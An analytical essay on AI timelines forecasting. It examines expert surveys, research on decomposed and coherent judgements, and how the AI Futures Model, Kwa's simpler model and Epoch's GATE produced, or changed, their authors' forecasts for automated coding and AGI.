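| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first round had 352 respondents, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) originally put full automation 122 years away, slightly later than in the recalculation above. The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and reports that the survey team still cannot fully explain the gap. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the survey does not capture any change in their views since then. About 10% of those invited replied,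 and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal AI Impacts sampled from.

### Estimates of a whole and of its parts

The experiments so far show that unaided inference can go badly wrong, but the comparison also needs people to supply their own inputs. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two roughly equal groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other answered a series of smaller questions, from which the experimenters could compute the result. The answers built from parts were more accurate, especially on problems about which people knew little.

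A person who knows little supplies poor parts, but an estimate built from them can still be better than that person's direct guess, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an estimate is the product of four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4, or four. That is better than a direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is typically wrong by a factor of two. If one bias pushes all four parts in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16, which is worse than either direct guess.

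Later results fit this pattern. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Building the answer from parts improved accuracy on the nine problems that involved extreme and uncertain values, such as totals in the millions, but not on the other six. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, with the same result. For more ordinary quantities, answers built from parts were often less accurate than direct estimates.

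MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends decomposition mainly for very uncertain quantities, and for cases where the estimator is more confident about the parts than the whole. It warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, and suggests dividing the problem in more than one way. People forecasting AI progress can do this easily. Someone who has extrapolated time horizons can also estimate a date from computing power, or from the fraction of the needed progress already made, and see whether the dates agree.

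Forecasting an AI milestone only partly meets MacGregor's first condition. The quantities inside a timelines model can be enormous, such as a thousandfold rise in the work AI systems do, but the output is a date. A forecaster who says "a decade or so" when her inputs imply 28 months is off from what they imply by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the errors people make about rolls of film. The second condition is even harder to meet, because the inputs can be as unfamiliar as the date.

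### Splitting a probability into cases

Many forecasts divide a probability into cases, which requires an average of the parts instead of a product. If B is some event that bears on A, then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, modelled the random error in calculating P(A) from judgments of its parts and compared it with the error in judging P(A) directly. Which error is smaller depends on how the person divides up the problem and how precisely she can judge each piece.

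Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for A are typically off by ten points, with independent errors, whether she judges A directly, assuming B, or assuming not-B. Let B be that AI companies keep raising their spending, and suppose she knows that B has a 50% chance. The formula averages her judgements of A with and without B, which reduces the typical error from ten points to about seven. If B instead has a 90% chance, nearly all the weight falls on the judgement that assumes B and the typical error is about nine points, so making two judgements instead of one improves her accuracy very little.

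She usually has to guess the probability of B as well. If that guess is also off by ten points, it adds little error as long as A is about equally likely whether or not B happens. If A has a 65% chance when spending rises and a 35% chance when it does not, the typical error is still only about eight points. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the error is nearly 11 points, slightly worse than a direct judgement. People naturally want to split a question on the event that matters most, but a mistake about that event's probability also adds the most error. Splitting on it may still be worthwhile, because it shows the forecaster what to find out next.

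### Whether the ranges improve as well

A timelines model usually produces a distribution, so its ranges need testing along with its central estimate. A forecaster is well calibrated if the truth falls inside her 80% ranges about 80% of the time. In *Divide and Conquer? Effects of Decomposition on the Accuracy and Calibration of Subjective Probability Distributions*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) compared distributions that people judged directly with distributions computed from their judgements of the parts. Computing distributions from parts improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

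The finding by Henrion and colleagues is the most serious evidence against the modellers in this group of experiments, because they tested the form of forecast that the modellers use. It does not contradict the gains that Armstrong and MacGregor found, which came mainly from estimates of extreme quantities and from single best guesses.

Arithmetic gives a reason to expect poor calibration in particular, because the parts can share a bias that the model ignores. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four estimates that are each typically wrong by a factor of two, but overconfidently enters a factor of 1.5 for each. Her model then reports a typical error of a factor of 2.25 for the product. If the errors are independent, the actual typical error is a factor of four, and her 80% range contains the truth about 55% of the time, the same as for each part. If one bias shifts all four parts together while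 her model treats them as independent, the actual typical error is a factor of 16, and her 80% range contains the truth only about 29% of the time. A person who judged the total directly might have given a wider range because the question felt hard.

### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

A researcher can also ask for several related forecasts and check whether they are consistent with one another. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, did this in two studies, extending the work on coherent judges that Collins and colleagues describe. They asked forecasters for extra probabilities that were logically related to the one of interest. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. The combined forecasts improved on a simple average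 by up to 30%.

Suppose Ana gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 30%, while Ben gives the event 40% and its opposite 80%. The simple average of their forecasts for the event is 55%. Ben's numbers add up to 120%, and the nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 30% and 70%. If Ana's forecast then counts three times as much as his corrected one, the combined forecast for the event is 60%.

The coherence theorem guarantees that Ben's total score improves when he moves to the nearest coherent pair, but it doesn't guarantee that giving Ana extra weight helps. The extra weight helps if people who give coherent answers also tend to know more or take more care, which could differ between groups and subjects. The gain from weighting is therefore evidence that coherence helps to identify good forecasters, but much weaker evidence that a model can turn a poor forecaster into a good one by making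 her numbers coherent.

The same method can test language models. Daniel Paleka and his co-authors, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), generate sets of related questions automatically and check the answers against rules such as these, where F is the probability that the model gives:

- **Negation:** F(P) + F(not P) = 1
- **Paraphrase:** F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same
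- **Consequence:** F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q
- **And/or:** F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)

For example, if a model gives 40% to P, 50% to Q and 30% to both happening, it has to give 60% to "P or Q" to be consistent. Other checks cover conditional probabilities. The paper measures a violation by the profit a trader could make by betting against the model's answers. It finds that models with fewer and smaller violations tend to have better Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

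If being able to do all tasks implies being able to do all occupations, and the survey's probability curves for the two never cross, then the AI researchers' answers would fail the consequence check at every date. Their answers also fail a version of the paraphrase check, because they change depending on whether the question gives a year and asks for a probability or gives a probability and asks for a year.

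A model can pass these checks without being accurate. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies all four rules above. More questions can expose it, because if P and Q cannot both happen and each has a 50% chance, "P or Q" must have a 100% chance, and the model would still answer 50%. But even a perfectly coherent forecaster can have no idea when a milestone will arrive. And if someone trains a language model specifically to pass the checks, passing them might no longer indicate accuracy, even if it did before.

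### Questions that take decades to resolve

Most of these experiments used quantities that the researchers could look up or events whose outcome they soon learned. The error in unaided inference should be much the same for questions about 2047, since people don't multiply any better when the answer matters or lies far in the future, and it may get worse. In the epidemic experiment, the growth-rate group's median answer was too low by a factor of less than three for the slow spread (fewer than four doublings) and by a factor of 67 for the fast spread (ten doublings). Errors in the inputs also grow with the number of doublings, so a longer horizon does not by itself make computing the better choice.

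Nobody can build up a track record of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, and this lack of feedback hurts direct judgement more than it hurts calculation. Forecasters can already inspect a formula for mistakes, and they can check one of its inputs, the doubling time of the time horizon, every few months.

The gains from building estimates out of parts carry over least well to AI timelines models. The number of film packs is, by definition, the number of households times the share that own the right camera times the packs that each of those households uses, so participants could only be wrong about the parts. They also knew something about households and cameras. In an AI timelines model, the equation is a guess, and forecasters have never observed some of the parts. The experiments provide almost no evidence of how much error a wrong equation adds, but the wide spread of dates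 from titotal's six curves suggests that it can be larger than any of the errors in inference described here.

Researchers can test whether forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known. Paleka and his co-authors released a set of questions that resolve in 2028, so that people can compare models' consistency now with their accuracy then. AI Impacts could run a similar test on the AI researchers by asking the same people both of its questions, showing them that their answers conflict, and asking for a new pair of dates. If most of them moved full automation up to the 2040s, they had probably given the late date because they missed an implication of what they already believed. If they moved high-level machine intelligence back towards 2100, the same was probably true of the early date. If they kept both dates and explained how the two events differ, they had not missed an inference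 that a model could correct.

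## AI timelines models whose results changed their authors' forecasts

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the April model that titotal had criticised. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each ran it with their own inputs and published both the result and the date they actually believed. They also published a history of their earlier forecasts, with reasons for many of the changes. A forecast can change along with a model because the forecaster discovers what her assumptions imply, enters new data, or replaces the assumptions. Only the first is logical learning, and readers can use the published reasons to roughly estimate how much of it took place.

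### How the model gets from time horizons to a date

The model's main milestone is the automated coder. The calculation of its arrival date runs roughly as follows:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model extends METR's trend to that horizon and converts it into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.
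2. Separate projections give the growth of the leading AI company's computing power and research staff, both of which slow down in later years.
3. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve. Tasks that still need people hold up the rest, because doing more of one task barely makes up for doing less of another.
4. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Doubling the coders does not double the experiments, since the extra coders end up waiting for computers.
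5. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. AI systems get better at this too, and replace the researchers they surpass.
6. The experiments make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and feeds back into the automation of coding and research taste.

The last step uses an equation from the economics of research:

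growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

If β is above zero, each improvement takes more effort than the one before. Dynomight's two conditions for a simulation to beat intuition are that its behaviour is complex and that people understand its rules. The model meets the first, since it has 33 parameters and nobody could follow its feedback loop through ten years in their head, but it is much further from meeting the second.

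### Measured inputs and guessed ones

Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that data support only some of the inputs and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR has measured past time horizons, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how fast computing power grows. But nobody has measured how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, and the model's 90% range for this speedup runs from 2 to about 200 times.

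The time horizon that an automated coder would need is also a guess. Kokotajlo's median estimate in December was three years, and Lifland's, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, was about 125 years. The two differ by a factor of about 40, or more than five doublings.

The most important guess is whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it will, because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the time horizon infinite by their definition. In a toy model, an AI starts a task ten points ahead of a person, who gains one point an hour. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, the person catches up after 100 hours, and that is the AI's horizon. If it gains 0.99, the horizon is 1,000 hours. If it gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up. A modest, steady improvement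 in the AI's rate of gain therefore makes the horizon infinite on a definite date, which cannot happen if the doubling time is constant.

A physicist who commented on the model disagrees that a superhuman AI would need an infinite time horizon. He argues that performance doesn't rise linearly with time and that an engineer's whole career contains only about ten years of actual coding. Chess programs, for example, are superhuman without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. The disagreement affects the forecast, because assuming a constant doubling time, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, moves the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

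### Why they built it anyway

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues give several reasons for modelling despite the guesswork. The most relevant here is that a forecaster has too many considerations to combine into an overall view without a quantitative framework. This is the claim that people cannot see what their beliefs jointly imply, though the group doesn't mention logical omniscience. They also found that models helped them decide which arguments deserved the most attention. Another reason is that a published model lets readers see why the group holds its views and change any guess they disagree with. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

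### Where the five years came from

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the April model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, or September 2028 if the horizon's doubling time stayed constant. The new model gave December 2031. He and his colleagues divide the five-year difference into four parts:

| Change | Approximate delay |
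|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller speedup of research before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The modellers attribute only about 0.6 years of the shift to a new measurement, which showed that horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than their old inputs implied. Most of the rest came from changes to the model. The new date of 2031 therefore mainly reflects a change in which equations the modellers find believable, rather than new evidence about AI. This breakdown is approximate, since the effects interact and their sizes depend on the order in which one makes the changes.

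Working out an assumption's consequences is different from replacing it, but often leads people to do so. The April model contained an assumption its authors had not noticed, that software never gets harder to improve (β = 0). Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles research effort. If β is zero, efficiency now doubles twice a year, and after five years it is 1,024 times higher. If β is one, it is only 63 times higher, compared with 32 times without help from AI. The doubled effort puts the company about one year ahead of schedule if β is one, and five years ahead if β is zero.

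The modellers had written the equation themselves and already had opinions about whether research gets harder. They learned that the equation conflicted with those opinions. This is logical learning, even though it came from inspecting the model's structure and not from the date it produced. The April date was a poor guide to their considered beliefs because it followed from an assumption they rejected once they saw it.

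### What Kokotajlo and Lifland did with the result

Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his intuition that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five. With his inputs, the model gave a median of 2029, which leaves a good chance of a much later date. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, then moved his median a year later, to 2030, out of caution.

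Lifland moved further from his model's result, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data that the model leaves out. He had made a similar adjustment to the April model's result, from December 2028 to 2030, and believes that it was right. One earlier case is limited evidence, but it is a reason to adjust the new result that does not depend on disliking it.

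The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a longer history. The forecasts in it are for AGI, which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median moved as follows:

| When | Median | Main reasons he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
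| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the April model gave earlier dates than he expected; AI also did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", presumably evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |

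Lifland's December 2024 update is the clearest case in the table of a forecaster learning from a calculation. The model's result differed from the one he had expected, and he changed his forecast by three years. We cannot tell how much of that change came from the model and how much from RE-Bench.

By November 2025 his AGI forecast was back at 2035. He had moved it earlier because of a model's results, then later again because of corrections and a better model. He may have learned something true from each result about the assumptions he had entered, but the early results moved his forecast towards a date he no longer believes. He might have moved it less if he had given the assumptions less weight until other people had checked them.

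Kokotajlo's AGI median moved less, from the end of 2029 in August 2025 to 2030 in November and December 2030 in January 2026. But several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, reported a much larger delay. They had compared the project's most likely year as of April 2025 with the new model's output for Lifland's median inputs. Kokotajlo told a reader that with his own inputs, the shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

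Even a single forecaster's inputs can produce several "model dates". Suppose she gives equal weight to doubling times of three, four and eight months, and to five, seven and 12 doublings. Multiplying the median inputs, four months and seven doublings, gives 28 months, but the median of all nine combinations is 36 months. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares the first from one year's forecast with the second from the next year's will see a delay of eight months even though the forecaster has changed nothing.

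### The update of April 2026

By April 2026 both forecasts had moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The equations had hardly changed, but the modellers had switched to METR's revised measurements, added results for three new AI systems, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).

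Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months, because it removes 1.6 doublings. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by 15 months if ten doublings remain. Both effects would be smaller in his version of the model, in which later doublings take less time.

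The change of target is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from a system with its horizon. But its measured horizon had already contributed to the shorter doubling time, so if he was impressed mainly because it could do longer tasks than its predecessors, he counted the same progress twice. He does not say in the update which of these reasons led him to change the target.

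The change in forecast was mostly a response to new evidence, which the model converted into a date. This helps a forecaster who can see that progress has sped up but can't tell whether to move her forecast by three months or three years. The change is not evidence that the model's assumptions had surprised anyone.

### Three methods that gave nearly the same date

In August 2026 the modellers did report a surprise. Time horizons had been an awkward basis for the forecast because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon was enough. The AI Futures Project's August update therefore added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the modellers prefer, extrapolates coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers).

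They first explain the uplift method with a model of only three inputs. An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of two, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

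| Input changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, estimated from Anthropic's surveys | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |

The present uplift, which researchers can measure today, affects the model's forecast more than the required uplift, which seems like the hardest input to guess. This is a practical reason to run more trials of how much AI helps programmers.

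The three methods gave similar dates, which the update describes as surprising. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs and let the calculation produce the dates. "I didn't do the math in my head," he wrote. The agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast, though he moved its median only one month earlier, and for a different reason. This is the closest change in the record to pure logical learning, because he changed his probabilities after learning what his guesses implied, without changing the guesses themselves.

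How much more confident he should be depends on why the dates agreed. If each method were equally likely to give any date in a ten-year period, three unrelated dates would fall within a year of one another less than 3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The methods may agree because they are accurate, but they also use the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. If those are wrong, all three dates could be wrong.

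The modellers acknowledge that they may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Lifland looked at the three-input model's results before he settled on his uplift inputs.

Brendan Halstead, a third author of the update, departed more openly from the model's results. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

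The August update also changed the question. Forecasts since then assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. Only some of the forecasters had assumed this before, so part of any difference between an old date and a new one may come from the change in the question.

### A check with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to the time horizon trend. The parameter that controls whether time horizon doublings get faster could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He built a simpler model in about 15 hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste. He calls its inputs "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timelines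 models and asking around.

Kwa assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ effective compute at which f is half)

A rough calculation with the midpoints of Kwa's ranges comes close to the result of his simulation. AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and raising that share to 99% increases the left-hand side by 5.1. Each unit requires about 17 times more effective compute, so the whole rise requires about two million times more. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, because software efficiency grows fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. At that pace the rise takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The simulation, which also includes feedback from automation and a slowdown in computing power after 2029, gives a median in 2032.

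Most of the date therefore comes from a short calculation. The simulation is more informative about which inputs have little effect on it. The date hardly depends on how much research relies on labour as opposed to computing power, though METR's note says one might expect it to, because both are growing so fast that research speeds up either way. It depends most on v and the rate at which software gets harder to improve. At the ends of Kwa's range for v, the rough calculation gives early 2029 and mid-2034.

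Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. He reached this view by trying variations of the AI Futures Model, so running them seems to have informed him, but he does not say what he expected beforehand. His model agrees with the AI Futures Model, on which it is based, but this is not independent confirmation because the two share many assumptions. The agreement does show that the AI Futures Model's early dates do not depend on its most disputed assumption, faster-than-exponential growth, which Kwa left out.

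His model also shows that a modelling choice can determine whether a milestone is ever reached. He assumes that AI approaches 100% of research tasks without reaching it, so he has to forecast when it will reach 99%. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% on a definite date. A reader of the August update raised a similar problem with uplift. If people must do the last 5% of the work, AI can make a company 20 times faster, but the company still needs its programmers.

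### Economists surprised by their own growth model

Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the world economy, in March 2025. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which pays for more investment. The third module is a standard economic growth model, in which an imaginary planner maximises the value of consumption over time by choosing how much to save and invest.

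Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who worked on GATE, knew the model would produce explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. Companies can build AI workers much faster than the human population can grow, and in many standard models a fast-growing workforce is enough to produce explosive growth. But in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), they write that they were surprised by how quickly the growth arrived. With the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They had expected the remaining tasks to hold the economy back more, which economists call the Baumol effect.

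A simplified calculation roughly shows why this happens. Suppose AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and the displaced workers move to the other 70%. With GATE's default for how well tasks substitute for one another, the combined output of labour rises about 2.5-fold, which is growth of 20% a year if it takes five years. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the rise would be only 1.4-fold, or 7% a year. An economist who accepted every assumption might still guess a figure far too low.

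Potlogea and Ho then tried to lower the model's growth predictions by adding uncertainty among investors, companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs. With all three included, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. They made the additions optional, partly because a modeller who keeps adding obstacles to growth may be forcing the result she wants. They concluded that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought.

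GATE's developers do not treat its numbers as forecasts. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's guide to the model says that the outputs depend on the assumptions and are not the organisation's own predictions. It recommends changing the inputs slightly when a result looks odd, in case the program has failed to find the planner's best choice. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, advises readers to treat its results as a qualitative description. Kokotajlo and his colleagues nonetheless list 2034 as the date that GATE "predicts" for AGI with its median inputs.

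A forecaster can reject a model's numbers and still learn from it without contradicting herself, as long as she has reason to think the lesson doesn't depend on whatever makes the numbers wrong. Potlogea and Ho have some reason to think this about their lesson on growth, because the model's growth result persisted with each obstacle they added. Their second lesson, that the world invests too little in AI, is weaker. GATE's planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence of underinvestment, but they grant that investors may see flaws in the model that they do not.

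The default run assumes a planner who acts for the whole world and knows exactly how much computing power full automation will take. Real investors do not know this, and each keeps only part of the gains. But Potlogea and Ho found that accounting for both differences lowered the planner's investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, and they could not explain the rest of the gap with actual investment. Until someone explains it, the $25 trillion figure is at least as good a reason to look for a missing assumption in GATE as to invest more in AI.

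## AI timelines models whose results rested on one assumption or a coding error

Potlogea and Ho found the surprising consequence of their model themselves, whereas outside critics found the one in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. That model's early dates depended heavily on a guess about how the trend in time horizons would speed up, and a coding error made the forecast another nine months earlier. People found both problems by running calculations that the modellers had not run before publication.

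### The time-horizon method

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's trend:

1. Start from the 15-minute horizon, at 80% success, that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten working years, and Jurkovic's was about six working weeks.
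3. Choose the present doubling time. Their median was about 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to nine.
4. Choose how the doubling time changes. In Lifland's version it stays constant in 45% of runs, shrinks by a tenth with each doubling in another 45%, and grows by a tenth in the remaining 10%.
5. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better systems than those they have released.
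6. Shorten the total to allow for AI's growing help with AI research.

The program repeats this thousands of times with different random draws. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027 and the 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039.

The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best human engineers on RE-Bench. It then adds time for seven further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland gave this method more weight, and its median was later, in December 2028. The critics focused on the time-horizon method, where the guess in step 4 matters most.

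### What "10% less time" implies

The write-up states the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth very briefly: "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The 10% was a fixed number with no range around it. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With a first doubling of four months and r = 0.9, this is 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which gives 21 months for seven doublings, as before, and 27 for 11. The 40-month limit appears because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The table gives the number of months for other rates of shrinking:

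| Each doubling is shorter by | 7 doublings | 11 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 44 | 80 | never |
| 1% | 27 | 42 | 73 | 400 |
| 5% | 24 | 34 | 51 | 80 |
| 10% | 21 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| 15% | 18 | 22 | 26 | 27 |

If each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, however small the percentage. At 1%, that date is 33 years away, and the speedup hardly changes when a target seven or 11 doublings off is reached. At 10%, the date is a little over three years away, and a target 20 doublings off arrives only 14 months after one seven doublings off, though it requires a horizon 8,192 times as long.

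If the model's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, any number of doublings will finish within 45 months of April 2025, or by the beginning of 2029. This assumption reduces the effect of a large disagreement between the two forecasters. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, and would take about 16 doublings to reach instead of ten. Their dates would be 28 months apart if every doubling took 4.5 months, but the speedup brings them to less than eight months apart.

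Few people have an opinion about whether r should be 0.9, but they can judge what it implies. With an eight-hour working day and a 160-hour working month, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 63% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland defends the general idea that doublings get faster as tasks get longer in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He argues that an AI system that can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skills for a 500-year task, while going from one minute to five means learning many unrelated skills. titotal was sceptical, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. titotal suggested that an amateur can get through a week's programming by copying code, but a year's project needs someone with experience.

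Both arguments are about whether doublings get easier. Neither gives much reason to choose 10% over 5%, but for a target 20 doublings away, this choice changes the forecast by 16 months.

### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

Lifland credits Peter Johnson, who commented on the model before titotal did, with leading him to several of its problems. Johnson's main complaint was that the forecast hardly depended on how long a task AI can do today. titotal made the same point by showing algebraically that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, not on the present or required horizon.

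A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter and adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the extra doublings would delay Lifland's superhuman coder by more than 13 years. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the delay is eight months.

In the full simulation, the most likely date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035. When Johnson showed him similar results, Lifland at first replied that medians from 2027 to 2035 seemed very different. He was right about the median, but it moved because runs with shrinking doublings happened to make up slightly less than half the total. The median is the date by which half the runs have finished, so it also depended on some of the other runs, which do respond to the starting horizon. The early part of the distribution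 came mostly from the shrinking runs and barely moved. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short.

His considered answer is that the test lowers the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the first doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable system should have a longer first doubling time, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Applying this rule down to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of 16 years, and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The forecast would then depend strongly on the starting horizon.

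That is a good answer to what to forecast in a world with weaker AI. But the published program did not make the adjustment, so anyone who entered a different starting horizon got a forecast that its authors would reject. The real forecast also still depends on the rate of shrinking. For AI as it was in April 2025, the shrinking runs still put every target within 45 months, before counting any help from AI research.

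### What it took to notice

Nobody had hidden the assumption, but by Lifland's account almost none of the people who reviewed drafts of *AI 2027* looked at the timelines write-up. A few professional forecasters did, but the project team mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs, and none of them raised these criticisms. Lifland knew he had assumed a simple rule, which he chose without spending much time on alternatives, but he seems not to have known that it made the starting horizon nearly irrelevant in almost half his runs.

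This supports the view that people learn from working out consequences, since anyone with the formula for a geometric series could have found the 45-month limit, but the model's readers and authors apparently had not. Running the model as intended would not have revealed the limit, because August 2027 looks like an ordinary forecast. The limit became obvious only when someone entered an absurd starting horizon and the answer hardly changed. A forecaster can learn what her inputs imply by running her model once, but she has to change them one at a time to learn which of them her forecast depends on.

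The guess about shrinking doublings was important, but the forecast did not depend on it alone. After a revision in May 2025, the two methods gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that someone very confident that doublings would not shrink should put the chance significantly lower, though still above 10%. Much of that remaining chance came from step 6, in which AI speeds up AI research. With Lifland's median inputs and a steady doubling time, steps 1 to 5 of the April model give a date of 2031, and adding step 6 brings it forward to September 2028.

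Johnson also objected to using both kinds of acceleration at once. One of the two reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for shrinking doublings was that METR's trend had recently sped up. If AI was already helping researchers, as step 6 assumes, that help might explain the speedup by itself, in which case the model would count the same evidence twice. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct, which is true but does not show that the data support both. He and his colleagues have since said that the recent speedup is weak evidence and that they rely more on conceptual arguments.

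### How Lifland chooses the rate now

In the May revision, Lifland replaced the fixed chance of shrinking doublings with one that starts at 25% and rises as the horizon gets longer. This fits his argument better, because he expects doublings to get easier for long tasks.

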